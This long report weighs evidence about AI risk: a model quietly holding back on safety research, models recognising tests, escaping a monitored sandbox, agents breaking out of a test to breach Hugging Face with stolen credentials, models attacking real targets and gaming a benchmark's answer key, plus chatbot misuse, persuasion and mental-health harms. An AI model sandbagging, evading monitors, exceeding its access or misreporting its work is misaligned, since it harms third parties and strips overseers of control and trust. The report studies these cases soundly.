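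OpenAI searched a large amount of Astra's reasoning and found no sign that it was trying to hide its abilities, influence decisions about its release, or obstruct safety research as a strategy. The company's simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious. Consistent with this, an extra instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. Much of the research also involved things that models learn to avoid, such as training another model to evade monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks safety research resembles the requests that models refuse, but not closely enough to trigger an outright refusal. But excessive caution doesn't explain why Astra didn't tell the user it was holding back. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that an aligned model would have told the user that it didn't want to help.

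The finding proves that a leading model can hold back on real work without its developer's monitors noticing. It doesn't prove that Astra has an unknown dangerous ability, since the capabilities version of the tasks showed what it could do. But testing for dangerous abilities looks a lot like safety research. If the same habit reduced a hacking score by the same proportion, a model that could solve 50% of the tasks would appear to solve about 31%.

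### Recognising a test

To hide an ability only from testers, a model would have to detect when it was being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it has become very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests of unreleased models. In one of these tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra more evaluation-aware than GPT-6 Astra, which Transformer had already described as remarkably aware.

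The 96% measures how often the question of whether it was in a test came up in the model's reasoning. It doesn't show how often the model decided that it was, or whether it then behaved differently. A model that was already following the rules would have no reason to change its behavior when it recognized a test.

A written remark is also only one sign that a model recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic examined Claude's internal activity. Anthropic found signs consistent with recognising a test in about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in less than 1% of real conversations. In a different test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in about 9% of transcripts. The figures can't be compared directly because the tests differ, but they suggest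 that models often recognise a test without mentioning it.

What matters for a safety claim is the difference in behaviour, which Vishwarupe and colleagues define as

> ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is how often a behaviour occurs in conditions that look like a test, and P_D is how often it occurs in conditions that look like real use. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer promises a rate below 10% in use. If recognising tests suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, ED is −0.20 and the real rate is 0.05 + 0.20 = 25%, so the promise is false although the model passed. The 20 points are invented for the example. If ED were zero, the 5% would be accurate even if the model recognised every test.

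An average score can't reveal ED. Suppose half of the runs look like tests. A model that always completes the task in those runs and never otherwise would score 50%, and so would a model that completes it half the time in both settings. More runs of the same mixture would make both scores more precise but wouldn't distinguish the models, so the tester has to score the two kinds of setting separately.

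Recognition can also change behaviour in either direction:

- In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models took more covert actions when experimenters suppressed their reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when experimenters added such reasoning. Recognition made these models look better than they were.
- Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. Recognition raised its score and made it look more capable than it was.
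- During a hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found in simulated repeats that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

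Mythos 5 therefore seems to have behaved worse because it believed it was in a test, or at least to have used that belief as an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of their training or because they were aware of the test.

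Anthropic has begun to measure whether awareness of being tested affects what its models do. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored how strongly signs of test awareness were connected to a choice the model made. The connection was strong in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because nobody can tell which way to correct the results without knowing the direction of the effect.

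Comparing the runs where a model mentions a test with the runs where it doesn't can mislead about whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. The most contrived scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise, and they may also be the most likely to elicit misbehaviour. There may also be few runs to compare. If a model mentions a test in 96% of 300 runs, only 12 remain, and good behaviour in all 12 would be consistent with a misbehaviour rate of up to 22%. Even in those 12, the model may have recognised the test without mentioning it.

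Making the test more realistic is a better approach. For AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, researchers built software that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company. When they ran real jobs through it, three Claude models from 2025 couldn't reliably tell the results from records of genuine use. The researchers then gave the models chances to sabotage safety research. None did, though two often openly refused the work. When asked, the models could still distinguish these scenarios from ordinary jobs because of the tasks they contained. AISI also accepts that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success.

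### What can reveal concealment

OpenAI found the problem with Astra by giving it the same work under two descriptions. A tester could check for a dangerous ability the same way, by presenting a task once as a safety test and once as routine work. The tester doesn't need to know the model's motive to detect a difference, but does need a lot of data. Detecting a difference between 10% and 16% four times out of five takes about 490 checklist items under each description, and more if items within a task tend to succeed or fail together. This method also misses any ability that the model withholds under both descriptions.

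Further training can recover abilities that a model has but does not display. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the full ability without the password. Training on a few good examples of the task was often enough. Training on one kind of task sometimes unlocked others. When the researchers had no examples but could grade the model's answers, training it with rewards for good answers often worked too.

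Greenblatt and colleagues warned that the method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good examples, which could happen if a model's hidden ability exceeded its testers' own. They had also deliberately trained their models to underperform, and a habit picked up in ordinary training might be harder to remove. As with any further training, a jump in scores is evidence of an existing skill only if it comes after very few examples.

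A third check is to compare scores on related tasks, because skills that depend on the same knowledge tend to rise together. Suppose a new model beats its predecessor by ten points in general microbiology, chemistry and laboratory troubleshooting, but scores 25 points lower in virology. The model may be refusing to answer, the developer may have removed virology from its training text, the questions may be faulty, or the model may be underperforming deliberately. The tester can investigate each possibility. A score far below chance is even more suspicious. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses will get about 25 right, and it will get ten or fewer less than once in a thousand tests. A model that scores that low has probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them, unless the answer key is wrong.

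Small irregularities in test scores are poor evidence of hidden capabilities. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests and mentions sandbagging as a worry, but acknowledges that the worry is more general than those scores. OpenAI had also changed when the model refuses high-risk requests, which might lower such scores.

Reading the model's written reasoning used to be the easiest method. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not strategically underperforming. This kind of evidence is now weaker because models can do more reasoning without writing it out. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, could solve mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was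 about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

AISI also tested whether models told to escape a simulated closed environment could do so without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the least protected environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, while earlier models stayed below 15%. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it succeeded in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

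All of these results show what models can do when someone asks them to avoid detection. OpenAI says the same of its own similar findings, and adds that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. But nobody had asked Astra to avoid detection when it did poor work on safety research, and its written reasoning usually did not reveal the problem. Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile for long and difficult tasks, where a model has to write a great deal. For short tasks, reasoning that shows no sign of concealment is only weak evidence that the model is hiding nothing.

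### How much a clean test should reassure

The value of a clean result depends on how often the test would have caught concealment. Let c be the share of concealing models that the test catches and f the share of honest models that it wrongly flags. If the probability of concealment before the test was q, then after a clean result it is

> P(concealing | clean) = q(1 − c) / [q(1 − c) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

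Suppose q is 5% and f is 5%. If the test catches 60% of concealing models, the probability after a clean result is

> 0.05 × 0.40 / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0200 / 0.9225 = 2.2%

The table gives the results for other catch rates, along with the probability after an alarm. All the figures are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Concealing models caught | Probability after a clean result | Probability after an alarm |
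|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 17% |
| 60% | 2.2% | 39% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 50% |

A clean result from a test that catches 20% of concealing models barely changes the probability that a model is concealing capabilities. At a catch rate of 5%, the test flags concealing and honest models equally often, so its result provides no evidence either way. A developer using that test could truthfully announce that it had found no sign of concealment, but readers would have no reason to be less worried. Even with the best test in the table, the probability of concealment after an alarm is only 50%, because concealing models are so rare that false alarms are as common as true ones.

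Running several tests is better than running one only if the tests can fail independently. Three clean results from independent tests that each catch 60% of cases would lower the probability of a hidden capability from 5% to 0.4%. But if a model that recognises one test recognises all three, the second and third add nothing and the probability stays at 2.2%. This is one reason to combine methods that rely on different things, such as matched descriptions and further training.

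The catch rate is the hardest number to obtain. Testers can estimate it by training some models to underperform and seeing how many their method finds. If they find six out of ten, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 26% to 88%, so after a clean result on a new model, the probability that it has hidden capabilities could be anywhere between 0.7% and 3.9%. Concealment that testers train into a model may also be easier to find than concealment that arises on its own. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, argues in a post that existing tests of whether models could cause harm covertly seem weak, because the models probably recognise the tests, may not be performing at their best, and could be holding back deliberately.

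People who already believe that a model is concealing something often answer a clean result by arguing that the model would hide it from the test too. This can be a valid criticism of a particular test, and it amounts to claiming that c is low. But someone who makes the same argument against every possible test is treating c as equal to f for all of them, so no result can change the probability. The claim then rests entirely on whatever first made the person suspicious.

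Some people even treat a clean result as a sign of especially skilful concealment. This is consistent only if concealing models pass the test more often than honest ones. If 99% of concealing models and 95% of honest ones passed, a pass would raise the probability that a model is concealing something from 5% to 5.2%, and a fail would lower it to about 1%. The two results can't both raise the probability, so anyone who would become more suspicious after either one is no longer using the test as evidence.

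The claim is testable only if the person making it names a result that would count against it. They might predict that the model will do worse when a task looks like a safety test, or that a few training examples will sharply raise its virology score. If careful tests find neither, they should lower their estimate, though not to zero. Anyone offering reassurance should be just as specific. "The same method caught 45 of the 50 models that we had trained to underperform" is more useful than "We found no sign of sandbagging" because it gives the reader a detection rate to put into the formula.

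## What public use since 2022 has shown

A test for concealment is hard to interpret because the model may notice that it is being tested. This is less of a problem with records of what models have done in the world. They involve real attackers, victims and computers, and they reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for. For instance, before its models broke into real companies in 2026, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no solution within its limits. But the public hears of an incident only if somebody notices it, reports it and attracts some attention, so the known incidents are a skewed sample.

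### How incident records mislead

Most incident counts have no denominator. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. These figures cover only the accounts Anthropic caught. If it caught half of all such accounts, there were about 1,700, and if it caught one in fifty, there were more than 41,000.

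Many incidents also go unnoticed. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, and the company acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the two it could reach had not detected the break-ins. The earliest break-in happened in April 2026 and stayed undiscovered for about three months, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic started looking for such incidents two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

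Since October 2026 the White House has required AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents. That should improve the record, but it will also raise the number of known incidents even if models behave no worse.

Press coverage distorts the picture further, because incident totals based on press articles partly measure what journalists found interesting. The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports, lists 16 reports about a single company that Claude Opus 4.7 broke into during a test, but only one about at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promoted eating disorders, self-harm and sexualised depictions of minors. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs another monitor that uses AI to classify events from press articles. In its entry *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities* (2026), the classifier labelled a leak of program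 code a "hazard" because the leak had not yet hurt anyone.

Even a well-documented case seldom shows whether the model made a difference. A burglar who used a satnav to reach a house could probably have found it with a map. Uplift trials measure that difference by using a comparison group, which a real crime lacks.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September that year. A group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state picked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which anybody can buy. They told it they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and their software split each attack into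 small jobs that looked legitimate on their own.

Claude searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. In one typical sequence, it worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

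Security researchers quickly objected. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that Anthropic left out the indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses that let other defenders look for the same attack. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes researcher Daniel Card, who called the whole thing a marketing stunt. The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. He meant that big companies benefit from rules that keep out their rivals. MITRE, which keeps a widely used catalogue of attacks, has since listed the campaign, but its entry largely restates Anthropic's account, so it adds little independent support.

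I think the objections weaken some of Anthropic's claims more than others. The claim that somebody used Claude to break into computers is credible, since the company had the records and was admitting that its own safeguards had failed. The claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work is less reliable because it depends on what counts as work. An ordinary scanning program also does nearly all the work if one counts requests sent to the target. Anthropic itself reported that Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check everything. Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the same group would have broken into without Claude.

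### Hacking with public models in 2026

Better evidence came the following year from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of them matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and focused especially on military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

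The most worrying part is that the group used AI agents to maintain its malware. Security companies normally slow spies down by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the spies to build new ones. Here, the agents checked whether security products detected the malware. When a product did, they rewrote and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. The human operator mainly stepped in to adjust the instructions.

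Anthropic published indicators of compromise this time. In July, Microsoft had also described one of the group's methods, taking over hotel wifi systems and sending guests to pages carrying malware. Microsoft's account supports the claim that the attacks happened, but not Anthropic's estimate of how much Claude contributed.

Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One man ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords their programmers had left inside. Another broke into a software company and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one part of that operation, the attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

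Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters were both dangerous before they had Claude, so these cases can't show how many additional victims resulted from its use. But skilled attackers found the public models useful enough to build their operations around them, which is consistent with the rapid growth in the length of hacking tasks that models complete in tests.

In one of these cases, an Iranian user was building surveillance malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but it refused less consistently when he broke the work into smaller pieces across several sessions.

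Anthropic calls these its most notable cases, not typical ones, and it can see only what happens on its own service. All the malicious hacking it found involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos, which have stricter safeguards. That is mildly reassuring, but Fable and Mythos had been available for a much shorter time, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

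### Biology and bombs

Anthropic's 2026 threat report also includes five cases in biology, which are harder to judge. The users were researchers, not terrorists planning an attack, and several were linked to state programmes. They hid their locations to use Claude from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve.

One researcher was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, work that could help people spot a dangerous natural strain or create one. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on stronger models block such work. Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical, such as with data analysis and study design.

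In another case, a classifier blocked a request involving a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform serving dozens of scientists. The platform's developer then sent the requests that Claude refused to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The safeguards worked as designed on Claude, but they may only have moved the request elsewhere.

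A third researcher had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed the request because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states to see how common such work was. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company doesn't think the cases show that an attack is imminent, but an Associated Press story carried by WDBO explains the limits of that reassurance. Safeguards on earlier models could focus on keeping novices away from known weapons. For today's models, which can help with complex research, Anthropic writes that "we cannot make that same assurance".

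A few people who carried out violent attacks had consulted a chatbot. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. He shot himself just before the explosion. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives and where to buy fireworks. Police called it the first such case they knew of in the United States. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information along with warnings. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. According to the FBI, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives made from ammonium nitrate and fuel.

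These cases prove that attackers use chatbots. They are poor evidence that the chatbots made a difference, because people built such bombs for decades with books and then with search engines. The GAO test had no comparison with a search engine, so it can't show whether the chatbot made a difference either. To learn whether the Las Vegas bomber gained anything, investigators would have to find a specific obstacle that had stopped him until he used ChatGPT, and his questions about fireworks don't seem to reveal one.

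### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The best-documented case of models doing serious damage on their own is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's detailed published account begins in May, when an agent in training needed a file that it couldn't reach. The agent left a note requesting the file in an internal store of software packages that many agents shared. Other agents found the note and began using the store to leave messages for each other. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

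OpenAI had several chances to stop this. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents in a hacking test, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to end. Agents kept control of the store until it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the flaws it knew of and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents built a new message board by writing messages in folder names.

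They then found another previously unknown flaw and got out. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers to their test and looked for a way in. One agent found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. On 11 July agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts about 17,600 actions in total over four and a half days.

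Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the attack three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed it to an autonomous AI system but didn't identify whose. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July. Hugging Face also used AI in its defence, which CSIS notes helped it reconstruct the logged events in hours instead of days.

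The models' task covered only the exercise, which weakens the objection that they had been told to hack. They also broke through real defences, so the usual complaint that hacking tests are artificial doesn't apply.

The case is much weaker evidence about public chatbots. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, played a smaller part, though one Sol agent reproduced an attack and ran code on a Hugging Face server. That agent ran without the public version's classifiers, and OpenAI believes its ordinary product safeguards would have flagged the behaviour.

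This is only partly comforting. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, concludes that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable, badly behaved model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. If he is right, a company's public chatbot can be safe while a model it is still developing is dangerous.

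### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. In 141,006 runs of hacking tests, it found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

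The search missed a case, so Anthropic widened it to 481 million transcripts and ended up with seven runs. The rate depends heavily on the denominator. Six runs in 141,006 is one in about 23,500, while seven in 481 million is one in about 69 million. Neither is the rate at which Claude attacks strangers in ordinary use, because the smaller set consists of runs in which the model was told to hack something, and in most of the larger set it had no opportunity to attack anyone.

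Anthropic also changed its account of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure, because Claude had written that it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It regretted taking Claude's stated beliefs at face value. First accounts of incidents therefore deserve some caution, whether they are alarming or reassuring.

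A batch of smaller cases emerged in October. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. Their system had already marked it as spam. According to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Claude sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and the police heard on 7 October.

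Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several more cases. When a university's analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the server and exploited it to run the calculation. Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map to reach data that normally costs money. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Claude agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

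Anthropic's comments to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* don't contradict the police account, and its own report called the real-world impact "minimal". That seems right for these cases. They are more useful as evidence of propensity, because the models repeatedly worked around obstacles instead of stopping when they couldn't finish a task as instructed. An agent with the same tendency and access to a bank's payment system could do far more damage.

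| Case | Models | Public product? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude, through Claude Code | Yes | Attackers tricked a product with its safeguards on |
| Russian espionage and data theft, 2026 | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | Yes | Criminals and spies used public models |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Mostly an OpenAI research prototype, also GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly no | Company test without the usual safeguards |
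| Break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests, 2026 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an early Opus 4.6 and a research model | No | Tests without the usual hacking safeguards |
| Actions on websites, disclosed October 2026 | Haiku 4.5, Mythos 5 and others | No | Company tests and internal use |

None of these cases involved a chatbot attacking anything while an ordinary user was chatting to it. In the cases involving public products, people misused them, while the cases of models acting on their own come from inside the companies. This may be partly because developers can search their own test records more thoroughly than their customers' conversations.

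### Distress and delusion

Harm through conversation does involve ordinary users of ordinary chatbots. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates might change.

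The figures can't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed, though many readers took them that way. Some users of any popular product are suicidal, and people in distress may be especially likely to seek out something that will listen at any hour. A US government survey estimated that 3.8 million American adults, or about 1.5%, made a suicide plan in 2022. If such a period lasted five weeks on average, about 0.15% of adults would be going through one in any given week. A share of about this size could therefore appear among ChatGPT's users even if ChatGPT had caused none of the cases.

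The match is partly luck, because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and not everyone in that state tells a chatbot. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless, because a chatbot could make thousands of people worse and thousands of others better while the total share barely changed. The relevant comparison is with how each person would have fared without it.

Later work has added detail but done less to explain causes. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that about one in 1,300 involved what it called reality distortion, such as confirming a user's false beliefs. According to The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing*, such patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise could come from changes in the models, or from people bringing them more personal problems.

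Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 for whom chatbot use might have had harmful consequences, most often by strengthening delusions. The count misses everyone whose doctor didn't ask about chatbots or didn't write down the answer. Still, a clinician who knows the patient can sometimes see a delusion grow as the patient's conversations with a chatbot continue, which is better evidence about that patient than a company's weekly percentage.

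The closest thing to a proper experiment came earlier, in March 2025. Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or voice and for different kinds of conversation. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers hadn't assigned people to heavy or light use, so loneliness may have led people to use it more. The trial also couldn't compare using a chatbot with not using one, because everyone had one.

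### Persuasion

Researchers have run large randomised experiments on persuasion, but not on mental health. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 models about political issues. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, the conversations moved opinions by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, made little difference.

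The persuasive models swayed people mostly by making many factual claims. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of these claims were inaccurate. A month later, roughly 40% of the persuasive effect remained.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier studies had measured for television-style adverts. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points.

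Chatbots can change political opinions, and the samples are big enough to leave little doubt about it. It is less clear whether they could swing an election, because the researchers paid people to complete the conversation, while a campaign would have to get voters' attention first, which is the hard part. If a campaign persuaded 1% of its opponent's voters to have such a chat, and each of them moved by 3.9 points, the average among all the opponent's voters would move by only 0.04 points.

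Someone who already has an audience is in a stronger position to spread a message. One Chinese company in Anthropic's 2026 report built an audience through more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks in April, over 4,700 invented personas, run by Claude, talked to at least 25,000 people who believed they were meeting humans. The company also hired real people for video calls to make the apps more convincing. It wanted money, but the same arrangement could carry a political message. A company whose own chatbot has a billion users has an even larger audience, and a small bias in the chatbot's answers would reach those users without a campaign.

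### What the absence of a catastrophe proves

ChatGPT has been public for four years, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has used a chatbot to kill large numbers of people. This is real evidence, but how much it is worth depends on what one is arguing against. If catastrophes happen at a constant average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

> P(no event) = e^(−rT)

The chance of four quiet years is 96.1% if the rate is 1% a year and 81.9% if it is 5%. Four quiet years are therefore only 0.961 / 0.819 = 1.17 times as likely under the lower rate. Someone who thought the two rates equally plausible in 2022 should now give the higher one a probability of 46%. The record would have to stay quiet for about 75 years to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

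The record refutes the most extreme claims. Suppose a hundred people in the world want to cause a mass-casualty attack, and a chatbot gives each a 10% chance of succeeding in any year. We would then expect ten attacks a year, and the chance of a year with none would be about one in 22,000. Either there are far fewer such people, or chatbots help them far less than that. But by the rule of three, four years without an attack rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year, and a rate just below that would still be terrifying.

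Using all four years also assumes that the danger has been constant, and it plainly hasn't. When the rate changes, the chance of a quiet record depends only on the sum of the yearly rates. Four years at 1.5% each add up to 6%, and so do two years at zero, one at 1% and one at 5%. The record is equally likely in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether the risk is low and steady or has just jumped.

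The latest models have not been public long enough to provide much evidence. Claude Fable 5.2 had been out for less than a month by early December 2026, and a month without an attack is only 1.003 times as likely if the yearly rate of attacks is 1% as it is if the rate is 5%. Attacks also take time to prepare. Someone who began a biological project with a model released this summer might still be ordering equipment.

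Biological attacks would probably have been few since 2022 whether or not chatbots made them easier. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001, the deadliest terrorist attack with a biological agent in recent decades, killed five people. CSIS points out that AI changes hacking sooner than biology because hacking happens entirely on computers. Attempts, arrests and near misses should be much more common than successful attacks, so we would learn more from studying them than from waiting for an attack to succeed. This makes Anthropic's cases in hacking and biology valuable, despite the problems with the sample.

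Common harms, by contrast, have produced plenty of cases in four years of mass use. In 1.5 million conversations, a rate of one in 1,300 means about 1,150 cases, with a sampling error of only around 6% either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the program that labels the conversations does so correctly. If it wrongly flagged one in every 2,600 harmless conversations, about half of those cases would be false alarms.

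Developers could even run randomized trials to measure how a safeguard affects signs of suicidal planning among users, which they could not do for engineered pandemics. Before giving a new safeguard to everybody, a company could give it to ten million randomly chosen users and compare them with ten million others. With 0.15% of users showing such signs, each group would include about 15,000 of them, enough to detect a relative change of around 3% in that share four times out of five.

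## How to combine the evidence into a degree of worry

Test scores, laboratory trials and the public record support different conclusions. Probability theory offers a better way to combine them than going with whichever is most vivid. It requires a precise claim, a starting probability, and a judgement about how strongly each piece of evidence favours the claim. The answer is only as reliable as those inputs, but anyone who disagrees with it can say which input they think is wrong.

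### A worked case

Suppose a company releases a chatbot to the public, and the worry is that it would enable novices to make biological weapons. A precise version of the claim might be that at least one in ten determined beginners with $50,000 and a year to spend could make a dangerous virus with this chatbot, while fewer than one in a hundred could without it. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

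The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 0.0204. Bayes' rule then gives

> odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio
>
> likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

An assessor might start with a 2% probability that a chatbot could guide a beginner through the whole job, then learn that it scores at expert level on a written virology test. A chatbot with that ability would nearly always score this well, say 95% of the time. One without it might still do so, because the test leaves out the manual work. If that happens 19% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.19 = 5, and the probability rises to about 9%.

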